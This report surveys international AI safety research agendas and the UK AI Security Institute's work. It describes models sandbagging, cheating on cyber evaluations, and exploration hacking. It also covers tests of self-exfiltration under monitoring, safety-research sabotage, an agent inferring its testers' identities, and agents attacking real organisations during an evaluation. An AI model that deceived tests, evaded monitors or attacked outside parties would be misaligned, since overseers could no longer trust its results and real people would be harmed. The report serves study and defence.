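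The companion report also divides the work more clearly than the main list. For instance, developers build the logging system, and the businesses that use the agent configure it for their own needs. But the report's measures are for agents that malfunction or are attacked or misused. They don't address the broader risk of an agent that works exactly as built and effectively pursues the wrong goal.

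### Which research can rivals share?

Both editions claim that much of this work is an area of mutual interest, and compare it with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. A faulty part that causes one company's aircraft to crash may resemble a part the other uses, and the crash may make passengers avoid flying altogether. The accident report helps both companies prevent crashes without revealing how to build a more efficient wing.

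The analogy works best for incident reports, but even there it has limits. A crash is usually public, while an AI incident may be visible only in the developer's own records. An account of how someone misused a model could also teach others to do the same, so companies might have to withhold details until they have fixed the weakness. A company can gain customers from a rival's failure if the public can tell their products apart, so Tegmark and colleagues go too far when they write that no organisation benefits from an AI incident.

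Developers seem to have little to lose by sharing work on several other topics. No developer benefits from having abuse images or weapons instructions in its training data, so filters that remove them have little competitive value. Standards for identifying agents are useful only if many companies adopt them. A company also gives away little by publishing its risk thresholds, though it may have to delay a product to keep to them while its rivals go ahead.

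Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared four areas of safety research against four risks of working with a rival in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They warn that sharing tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities could leak sensitive national security information to the rival. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus cite the paper in support of sharing.

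According to the 2025 edition, a country may want to warn others that a new system poses a global risk, but methods for drawing out *more* dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues call better tests of dangerous abilities a shared global interest and do not repeat that caution, though they make a general exception for sensitive intellectual property. The earlier wording is more helpful to an official deciding what to send abroad, because it suggests sharing the finding and, in the riskiest fields, keeping the method private.

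Some safety research can also make AI more capable. A tool that helps defenders find software flaws can also help attackers find them. Methods for supervising very intelligent systems could encourage companies to build systems that people can't reliably monitor. Bengio and colleagues warn against using safety to justify research that brings no net safety benefit. A government that shared such methods with a rival might improve the rival's products as much as its safety.

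Hardware-based verification is the most promising method and perhaps the hardest to agree on. Special features in computer chips could show who is running what, and how much, without revealing a model's details, so two countries could check that each was keeping an agreement. But both sides would have to trust the hardware, and rivals may doubt each other's chips for the same reasons they doubt each other's promises. Joint research on the chips could start before that trust exists, since each side would want to look for weaknesses in them anyway.

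### Does the list set priorities?

The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for research areas that are both widely agreed to be valuable and "prioritised". The first edition achieved the broad agreement. It described dozens of problems and marked a few as important or neglected, but it did not rank them, estimate costs, set deadlines or assign the work to anyone.

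The second edition goes further by naming the three critical groups, but these are very broad. The seven policy areas contain about 35 directions, all presented as urgent, and five more cut across the areas, so a funder with enough money for five projects would still have to choose. The second edition gives no cost estimates, and its timing is loose. Better tests of dangerous abilities, for example, may be critical within "several months".

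Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities, but acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research. Both can be true if the contributors agree on which problems to include but not on how to rank them. Adding a problem takes very little away from the other contributors, whereas ranking the problems would put somebody's field last.

A single ranking might not suit every funder. A country with strong biology laboratories should probably choose differently from one with a large chip industry, and the best choice also depends on what others already fund. But the list could have helped funders make their own rankings by estimating how many people work on each problem, what progress would cost and what would count as a solution. The 2025 edition did cite a survey that found too little work on model organisms, a subject that no longer has its own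 section in the 2026 edition.

People whose main concern is human extinction object instead that much of the list has little to do with it, and that many of the relevant items are too broad to help a researcher decide what to try next. Loss of control is only one of the seven policy areas, though work on biological weapons, open-weight models and secure testing also bears on the worst outcomes. A more focused list would probably have had less support, since not all contributors share this concern.

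In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, which is about the first edition, Singapore's officials defend the list on other grounds. They insist that it is "not merely a list of ideas" and present it as a common language for governments, particularly in Southeast Asia, that want to coordinate research and regulation. Even without a ranking, a common language would help two governments notice that they were funding the same project, but it would not help them decide whether either should fund it.

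The first edition of the Singapore Consensus deliberately omits political questions, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. Both editions exclude research on AI policy, and the second excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. These limits make agreement easier, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that a lack of technical knowledge is the main obstacle to managing AI risk. They think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that market incentives alone were not enough to make companies use them. One of their research priorities is to understand why companies fail to apply safeguards they already have, which is hard to study without considering policy.

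## How was agreement reached on the international documents?

The Singapore contributors agreed on which problems to list, but not on how to rank them. This outcome was likely because the procedure never required anyone to choose between two topics. The chair of the *International AI Safety Report* can settle a dispute alone. Neither process commits a government to act, or to agree with what its nominee or staff helped to review.

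### Singapore: a draft, then comments

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised the one-day meeting with support from the country's digital ministry, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. As Song and colleagues describe the process, a planning committee of eight academics first prepared a consultation draft based on the *International AI Safety Report* and thirteen other frameworks, including one by NIST, the US standards agency. More than 100 participants from 11 countries received the draft and discussed it on 26 April 2025. It then went through several rounds of changes in response to written and spoken comments. Euronews (2025) reported its release on 8 May.

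Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) followed much the same steps, but started from the 2025 text and met for two days. All eight committee members stayed on and six more joined, including an IMDA official, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers. IMDA had also supported a workshop on the first list's strengths and gaps. The event page, Concordia AI's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, showed 38 people attending.

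A committee that writes the first draft has a lot of influence, even if it accepts every comment, because a topic already in the draft will probably stay unless someone objects, while a participant has to notice a missing topic and argue for adding it. Both editions name the committee members, but their accounts of the process do not explain how the organisers chose them or decided whom to invite.

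Those accounts don't mention a vote or a way to record dissent either, so readers can't tell whether most participants considered a problem urgent or a few wanted it included and the rest went along.

The listed contributors took part and had the chance to comment, but they did not necessarily approve every paragraph. Singapore's officials describe the result more strongly in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, as the "shared priorities of over 100 AI experts".

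The mix of participants was still unusual. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta worked on the same text as researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group joined in 2026. Neither participant list includes anyone from DeepSeek or Moonshot, two of China's leading developers. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office took part in both years. No US federal agency appears on either list, and the closest in 2025 was someone from New York City's technology office.

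### The International AI Safety Report: the chair decides

The UK commissioned Bengio to chair the report, according to the UK government's notice about the process, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the chair the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording.

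Bengio and colleagues report that outside specialists commented on early drafts of the 2026 edition. A consolidated draft then went to the panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers considered all the comments and made the changes they thought appropriate.

The 2024 rules required the panel to meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio presiding and trying to reach consensus. If members still disagreed, he decided. Members then saw a near-final version, and anyone who still objected could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. These rules applied only to the first report. But when officials updated the UK government's notice in July 2025, during work on the second report, it still mentioned the option of recording dissent.

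Governments can object in public but have no veto. A government therefore cannot make the writers delete an embarrassing finding, for instance that its own rules overlook the riskiest models. But it can ignore the finding later, since it never accepted it.

The nominees came from different professional backgrounds, and their "technical feedback" presumably varied as well. The UK government's 4 July 2025 list of the panel for the *International AI Safety Report* included a computer scientist from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the chief technology officer of Sony, and the director general for EU and foreign relations at Türkiye's industry ministry.

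Britain has more access to the process than the other governments. Nine members of the 2026 secretariat worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advised Bengio on which writers to recruit and coordinated edits after the panel had commented. No other state had its own staff doing that work, though this did not give Britain control over the findings.

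Almost everyone who wrote the 2026 edition came from institutions in Europe and North America. China had a nominee on the panel, and two Tsinghua professors were among the senior advisers. The eighteen companies listed as industry reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta but no Chinese companies, even though the report is partly about Chinese models.

The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments, the individual writers, or even the chair, who is ultimately responsible for it. Its authority has to come from its evidence and the competence of the people who checked it.

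### The missing American signature

The United States took part in this process for most of two years. In February 2024 the panel included Saif Khan, an adviser at the US Department of Commerce, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The July 2025 list still had an American nominee, Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department. That list covered 30 countries, and the list in the 2026 report covers the same countries except the United States.

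Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had declined to support the report. He said the country had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a journalist's request for an explanation, so it is unclear whether American officials disliked something in the text or wanted fewer international commitments.

The second explanation seems more likely, because signing would have committed the United States to so little. Supporting the report does not mean endorsing its findings or any policy, and the United States could have recorded an objection to a particular passage in a footnote. The practical loss is also small, since many of the writers work at American universities and research groups, and the largest American developers reviewed the draft. But the report's supporters have lost a political argument, because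 they can no longer tell a sceptical minister that the American and Chinese governments both support the process.

### The UN panel: a vote on people

Unlike the other two processes, the United Nations panel gives every member state a say in who writes for it. The General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. The United States could have forced a vote. On the same day, it requested one on a different resolution, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

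The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for a panel of 40 experts. The Secretary-General recommends the experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Members serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel does not cover military AI.

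The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. The US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 member states did not vote.

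The result shows broad support for having the panel but is little evidence of support for its science, since the members had not yet written anything. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to a state-owned bank, so not all the reservations concerned the panel's mandate. Although the US government voted against, two of the 40 experts are from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

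The resolution contains no rule for settling disagreements among the members. At the February meeting, Britain's delegate urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the mandate as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argued in July 2026 that the members should also publish itemised declarations of interest, as experts at the European Medicines Agency do.

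### What the climate panel does differently

The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the UN panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). According to the UK government, the founding principles of the *International AI Safety Report* also drew on IPCC practice. Neither the panel nor the report adopted the IPCC's most distinctive step, in which governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

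IPCC scientists write a long assessment and a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from the member governments then go through the summary line by line and have to reach consensus on the wording. The scientists attend and can refuse a change that contradicts the assessment. If governments cannot agree, those that object can have their views recorded. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in later negotiations.

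| | Who chooses the writers | How disputes end | What governments accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | The organisers and their committee | Further rounds of comments | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | The chair decides | Nothing, though they nominate reviewers |
| UN panel on AI | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints | The resolution sets no rule | The membership |
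| IPCC | Senior scientists, mostly from government nominations | Governments negotiate until they agree | The wording of the summary |

Line-by-line approval is slow, and one delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. That is far too long for a list of AI research priorities. Governments would also have a reason to weaken such a list, because calling a problem urgent could lead people to ask why they are not funding work on it.

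The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle option for the UN panel, in which an advisory council could amend the text and approve the final report. The council would aim for consensus but could fall back on a two-thirds majority, and the report could include notes of dissent. No single state could then block a finding, and readers would learn who disagreed. The General Assembly did not adopt this proposal, and under its resolution governments hear the panel's report but do not approve it.

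### Measuring agreement

Another approach is to ask experts for numerical ratings. The Delphi method does this over several anonymous rounds. Participants give a rating and their reasons, read what the others wrote, and can then change their answer. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a famous professor's opinion carries no extra weight. Reading each other's reasons also lets participants find out if they disagreed only because they had interpreted a question differently.

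In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Among other things, the experts estimated how likely each risk was to lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimate, assuming current practices continued, was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. These percentages are hard to interpret because a million deaths and $100 billion in losses are very different outcomes.

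The results partly match the international documents. Weapons and cyberattacks scored high, as they do in the Singapore document. But environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, were among the five risks that stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed realistic countermeasures. Environmental harm is no longer a separate subject in the *International AI Safety Report*, and neither risk is among the Singapore document's policy areas. Competition between developers tied for the highest severity score, but the Singapore document leaves out most of that problem because it excludes policy research. The contributors to the international documents may well agree with the 272 experts about the dangers, but they had already settled what their texts would cover.

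Rating risks is different from rating research, because scientists may be able to do little about a grave risk. The closest thing to a ranked research agenda is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 researchers invited rated 105 technical topics.

Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5 to answer two questions. One was whether solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The other was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the two averages, so the maximum was 25. These topics came top:

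| Research topic | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
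| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The ranking depends on very few people. Only three rated the importance of the top-ranked topic, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its score would have fallen to 19.83 and it would have come third. If one had given it a 3, it would have come sixth. Another 29 topics had too few ratings to rank. Respondents also chose which fields to rate and were asked to stay within their expertise, so many were probably judging the importance of their own work. Only one of the respondents who gave their affiliation worked mainly for a government.

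The ranking is therefore weak evidence about any single topic. The general pattern is more reliable. Nine of the top fifteen topics concern evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. Asking two questions also showed where a topic's importance differed from what funding could achieve, which a plain list cannot show. Respondents gave access control (restricting who can reach a model and how) 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for what $10 million could achieve. A small foundation should probably leave that topic to a government with a much larger budget.

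### Is the consensus real?

Max Tegmark, one of the Singapore organisers, told Euronews that the Paris summit of February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, had created a false impression of disagreement. Two months later in Singapore, British officials and researchers from American companies worked through a shared list of research problems with Chinese scientists. Individuals can support such a list much more easily than states can sign a declaration, but the meeting shows that the dispute in Paris was not mainly about which technical problems need solving.

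The survey gives him some support. It closed more than seven weeks before the Singapore meeting, and respondents answered anonymously, so they were not following the Singapore text or giving in to group pressure. They still favoured testing for dangerous capabilities and deception, and monitoring agents, all of which are on the Singapore list.

A sceptic can reply that these exercises drew on the same literature. O'Brien and colleagues took their topics mainly from a 2024 review by Anwar and colleagues, also a source for the Singapore draft, and invited the lead author of each paper that illustrated a topic. The Delphi study used a catalogue of risks by Slattery and colleagues, another of Singapore's sources. The contributors overlap too. Stephen Casper, Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray all helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, contributed to the 2026 Singapore list and co-authored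 the Delphi study. Bengio, who has a leading role in both the report and the Singapore list, also signed the message releasing the first findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. If a topic was missing from the literature in 2024, each of these exercises could easily have missed it too.

This overlap is natural in a small field, where any panel of specialists will include people who know one another. The absence of some groups is a more serious concern. Machine learning researchers who consider most safety research a distraction have little reason to travel to Singapore to edit a list of safety research topics. Ordinary users are also largely absent, except through civil society groups, although the Delphi experts judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks.

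The *International AI Safety Report* is less open to the charge of selection. Its writers include Sayash Kapoor, and its senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, both of whom have argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction, are also senior advisers. A statement that remains after all four have reviewed it is unlikely to reflect the views of only one faction. However, they reviewed a summary of evidence and were not asked to agree on which research should come first.

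Broad wording is harder to defend. A company that wants to release its models quickly and a regulator that wants to prevent this can both support research on risk thresholds, because neither knows yet where the thresholds will be. Their agreement can be sincere but still collapse as soon as someone proposes a specific threshold.

The Singapore text does more than collect every participant's favourite subjects, because it contains at least one unwelcome judgement. The 2026 edition is noticeably less enthusiastic about interpretability than the 2025 edition, even though several participating organisations work on it. But without a record of dissent, readers cannot tell whether the interpretability researchers were persuaded, were outnumbered or did not notice the change.

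The evidence so far supports the claim that researchers from rival companies and countries consider these problems worth studying, but not that they consider them the most urgent. To find out, the organisers could give each participant 100 points to divide anonymously among the topics, once before the meeting and once after it, and publish the totals by country and type of employer. This would take little work, since Saeri and colleagues managed three rounds with more than twice as many people. If American and Chinese participants put most of their points on the same few topics, funders would have a strong reason to start there. If everyone backed their own field, the list would mostly reflect who attended.

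## What does the UK's AI Security Institute want researched?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can choose research subjects without getting rival companies and countries to agree on them. It published its agenda, *Our Research Agenda*, on 6 May 2025, ten days after the first Singapore meeting. The agenda gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced models make much worse, and problems that a government body is best placed to solve. Like the first Singapore list, it doesn't rank its subjects or set deadlines, but AISI already had teams working on most of them.

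### Risks, tests and remedies

AISI studies six areas of risk. Cyber misuse and criminal misuse cover the use of AI to attack computer systems or commit other crimes. Dual-use science covers models whose scientific skill is useful but could also help someone do harm. Autonomous systems covers models that act harmfully without meaningful human oversight, and human influence covers manipulation. Societal resilience, added in 2025, covers the effects of widespread use, such as overreliance on AI or markets that become unstable when many agents interact.

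The usual method is to work out how a harm would come about, list the abilities it requires, and test models for each one. For self-replication, in which a model copies itself across the internet, the institute wrote 50 tasks. In one, the model has to smuggle out a model's parameters while doing a legitimate job, and another AI system watches for anything suspicious.

The tests for criminal misuse were cruder. AISI sent models many reworded requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling money without alerting auditors. Another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. This measures whether a model complies, but a criminal might have found the same advice with a search engine. AISI therefore planned uplift studies, like those in biology.

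Other researchers at the institute work on the tests themselves. Some develop statistical methods for tests with few runs and try to predict a new model's scores. Others try to get the best possible performance out of each model so that the tests do not understate its abilities.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI wants tests for three forms of it. A model might do badly because it recognises the test, behave well until a date by which testing is probably over, or misbehave so rarely that testers miss it. Even 1,000 test runs without misbehaviour would not rule out the third form.

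The remedies fall under safeguards, control and alignment. AISI's safeguards researchers attack the protections on companies' models and look for ways to strengthen them. They found that leading models, acting as agents, complied surprisingly readily with requests to carry out harmful tasks, even without any trick to get around their training.

The control team builds imitations of AI companies' internal software and tests whether monitoring would catch a model that tried to steal its own parameters or other secrets, set up an unmonitored copy of itself, or sabotage safety research. The alignment team works on what to do once models become too capable for human auditors to check. According to AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, control does not work reliably at that point.

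### From "Safety" to "Security"

The institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2025. The government wanted a stronger focus on security risks, including risks to national security, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) by techUK, a trade association for technology companies.

Crime is the clearest addition to the institute's work. In April 2024, the institute was testing models for cyber, chemical and biological risks, for autonomy, and for the strength of their safeguards, according to its *Fourth progress report*. A year later, it was also working on criminal misuse with the Home Office and law enforcement.

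The most obvious omission is bias and discrimination, which none of the six risk areas covers, although an AI system that unfairly rejects job applicants could harm many people. Otherwise the agenda is broader than the word "security" suggests. It includes AI's effects on jobs and users' wellbeing, as well as alignment and control, where the danger comes from the model and may involve no outside attacker.

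After a year of building tests, AISI announced in March 2025 that it would do and fund more research on reducing the risks that those tests measure. This may have been a more important change than its new name, which it had adopted a month earlier.

### How the alignment team finds research problems

The alignment team chooses problems by looking for gaps in safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a highly capable system, so the team writes sketches with gaps where evidence is missing.

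As AISI describes the method, the team starts with a proposed way of aligning AI, such as a training technique, and writes down what would have to be true for it to produce a safe system. It then looks for claims on that list that lack support. Where it can, it restates each one as a self-contained problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science. Finally, it looks for experts in that field who are not working on alignment and offers to fund them.

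The sketch is mainly a way to coordinate researchers. They tend to pick elegant or easily tested problems, which can leave an essential part of the argument neglected. A shared sketch also lets several groups work at the same time. For example, one hole is how to find the inputs that would make a model behave maliciously. Interpretability researchers can work on this without decoding the whole network, while people who design training methods assume a solution exists.

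The team began with honesty, because a deceptive system could hide the information people need to judge whether it is safe. If a system were reliably honest, people could ask it whether a plan would cause harm. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general.

To support claims about honesty, the team wants "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with a certain property, given enough time, data and computing power. The team considers this a middle course between experiments on today's models, which may reveal too little about future ones, and a full mathematical proof that a system is safe, which may be too hard. However, an asymptotic guarantee is useful only if separate evidence shows that a real training run comes close enough to the ideal one.

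### A worked example: debate

Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check. Two systems argue, people judge parts of the argument, and the designers try to write rules under which the honest side wins. The team's safety case sketch has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
2. The game, if played well, rewards correct answers.
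3. The systems will behave much the same way once people start using them.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The second claim has a well-known weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest system could defend a false answer by splitting it into two smaller claims, splitting each of those in two, and so on for 30 rounds. The debate stays short because it follows only one path through this tree, but the tree has more than a billion endpoints (2^30), and the mistake could be at any of them. The honest system may detect that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to show where the argument fails.

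In terms of complexity theory, the dishonest side can build its argument in polynomial time, which grows manageably with the size of the problem. The honest side may need exponential time to refute it, which grows so fast that the refutation soon becomes impossible to carry out.

The team is developing a new version of debate to deal with this. One system, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, judges how likely each step is to be true. The new version may work only if arguments are stable, so that a small error in one step does not overturn the conclusion. Many real arguments are unstable. For instance, a debater who misunderstands the question at the start will get everything afterwards wrong.

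In some areas of theory, mathematicians have proved "threshold theorems" that show how to turn an unstable calculation into a stable one. The team wants outside researchers to investigate whether similar theorems hold for arguments in ordinary language. A complexity theorist could work on this without knowing much about how companies train AI models.

A related experimental question is how often obfuscated arguments arise in practice. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, the Alignment Project, the fund through which AISI and its partners pay for outside research, asks for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could use this strategy successfully. If such arguments turned out to be rare, the mathematical problem would become less urgent.

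The other three claims also have weaknesses. A model could undermine the first by avoiding certain actions during training, so it never learns the behaviour its trainers want. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The team wants someone to train models to do it, then look for ways to detect and prevent it. The third claim may fail when real questions differ from the training questions. Continued training during use could help, but only on average.

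The fourth claim may be the most troubling. Learning theory can usually guarantee a small error rate, ε. If ε is 0.001, a system that answers a million questions gets about 1,000 wrong. Random errors might do little damage, but a scheming model could make its errors on the questions where a wrong answer would help it most. One possible remedy is to average many answers so that no single answer is decisive. The team acknowledges that this does not resolve high-stakes settings, where one dishonest answer could be disastrous.

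### The problem list by field

The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* sets out two main questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. The project sorts its problems by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental, and tells researchers to go straight to their own field.

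The table gives examples from the project and the alignment team. Matching them to fields required some interpretation, because the team often states a problem without naming a field.

| Field | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Complexity theory | Find debate rules under which an honest system can refute a false argument without exponential effort |
| Game theory | Work out whether training brings debating systems to the point where honesty is the best strategy |
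| Learning theory | Work out which change in the training data would cause a given change in behaviour |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Guarantee that a model tries enough different actions during training |
| Cognitive science | Design the human judge's task so that predictable errors do not decide the result |
| Interpretability | Find the inputs that would make a model behave maliciously |
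| Benchmark design | Measure the quality of research advice when no single answer is correct |

The last problem is hard because companies may soon rely on AI models for advice on safety research, and there is no answer key for checking that advice. The project also calls for a benchmark whose scores do not rise merely because models become more capable in general. Otherwise, a very capable model that gives subtly bad advice could score well. According to the project, there is no known earlier work on this.

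Most of the theoretical problems need skills that are uncommon among machine learning researchers. AISI estimates that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment and still have enough to do on the problems already identified. The Alignment Project deliberately chose areas that it thinks AI safety researchers underrate. Its advisory board includes the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and Marcelo Mattar, a professor of psychology and neural science, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) from DSIT, AISI's parent department.

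Researchers outside AISI may simplify a problem so much that their solution has little to do with real AI systems. To guard against this, the Alignment Project offers grant recipients an AISI researcher to discuss their work with. The project has since closed to new applications.

### What AISI learned in 2026

Test results became harder to trust. As of December 2025, AISI had not caught any model sandbagging unprompted during testing, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. By July 2026, it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging makes it look less capable, so testers now have to watch for both overestimates and underestimates.

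Limits on computing power are another source of error in tests of AI agents. AISI found that raising the limit changes an agent's measured ability and how fast AI appears to be improving. A government that compares models under an old limit could therefore underestimate the latest ones.

In April 2026, the institute placed an agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the people running it, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this could probably also work out that it is being tested.

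The 2025 agenda included plans to research whether models would sabotage safety work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes tests that vary the purpose of the research, the type of task, the model's autonomy, and whether the model faces replacement. The paper lists evaluation awareness among the limitations.

In May, AISI published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a wider study of oversight based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. AISI concluded that existing methods largely work on today's models but depend on features that may disappear, such as reasoning written in text that people can read. It identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and judged that newer methods are not ready to replace the existing ones.

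The experts disagreed about whether monitoring an AI system's actions will be enough to prevent harm. The answer affects how AISI should divide its effort between control and alignment. If monitoring is enough, developers can rely on control for much of their protection against harm, but otherwise they need stronger evidence that a model is aligned before they use it. In December, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) still described the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

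AISI reported in August that one of its own cyber evaluations had gone wrong. It had given agents internet access, and some took sustained action against real people and organisations. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means attacking software that other people rely on. AISI later found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also made such attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

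The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It tightened internet controls, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing. The pause shows a difficulty with the more realistic tests the agenda calls for, because the features that make a test realistic can also let an agent do real damage.

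Some of the control research has moved from simulations to real systems. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's outgoing chief scientist, recalls that no developer had control measures when the institute began this work, so researchers had to invent defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that check what their models have done, he writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). By July, AISI was testing frontier companies' internal monitors.

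AISI also split up its original safety case team, because different risks need different work. When companies already have defences against a risk, such as biological misuse, AISI's researchers can try to break them. For alignment, the researchers still have to work out what a defence would look like.

In the 2025 agenda, the control team chose to concentrate on AI systems that work inside AI companies, anticipating one of the institute's main concerns in 2026. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were now emerging during development, before release. The following month, the institute's directors raised the matter with the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and he read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee (Byrne, 2026, *Today's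 AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors described evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development, and called how far this would go "highly uncertain".

### Objections to the agenda

AISI gives no details of its work on dual-use science and withholds other methods and objectives because they are sensitive. This is reasonable, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon, but it means a funder cannot tell whether a topic missing from the agenda is neglected or unpublished. AISI does release some results. In October 2026, it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models works well, but that the effect may not last if the models are trained further.

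The alignment work can also seem too theoretical and too focused on debate. The Alignment Project says many of its alignment questions concern debate and similar methods because its staff and collaborators have worked on those so far, not because it judges them more important. The alignment team also admits that it is far from having a safety case based on asymptotic guarantees. Irving, who is leaving to start an alignment organisation that will pursue several approaches, doubts that any single one is likely to work.

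One commenter on AISI's post did not expect debate to succeed but thought many of the problems would be useful anyway. The commenter's main worry was that some ideas, such as "systematic human error", are too broad to define mathematically before anyone applies them. The team replied that it could start with a weaker assumption, that people are wrong about some unknown small share of questions. The debate rules could then require checking whether errors in that share would change the answer, and reporting uncertainty if they would. This answers one problem well, but it still relies on a guess about how often people are wrong.

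Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, raise a different concern, that AISI could overstretch its technical staff. They say it should avoid, for example, becoming a research funder. But the alignment team relies on paying outsiders because its own staff could not cover so many fields. Advising those outsiders does take up researchers' time, even when partners contribute much of the money.

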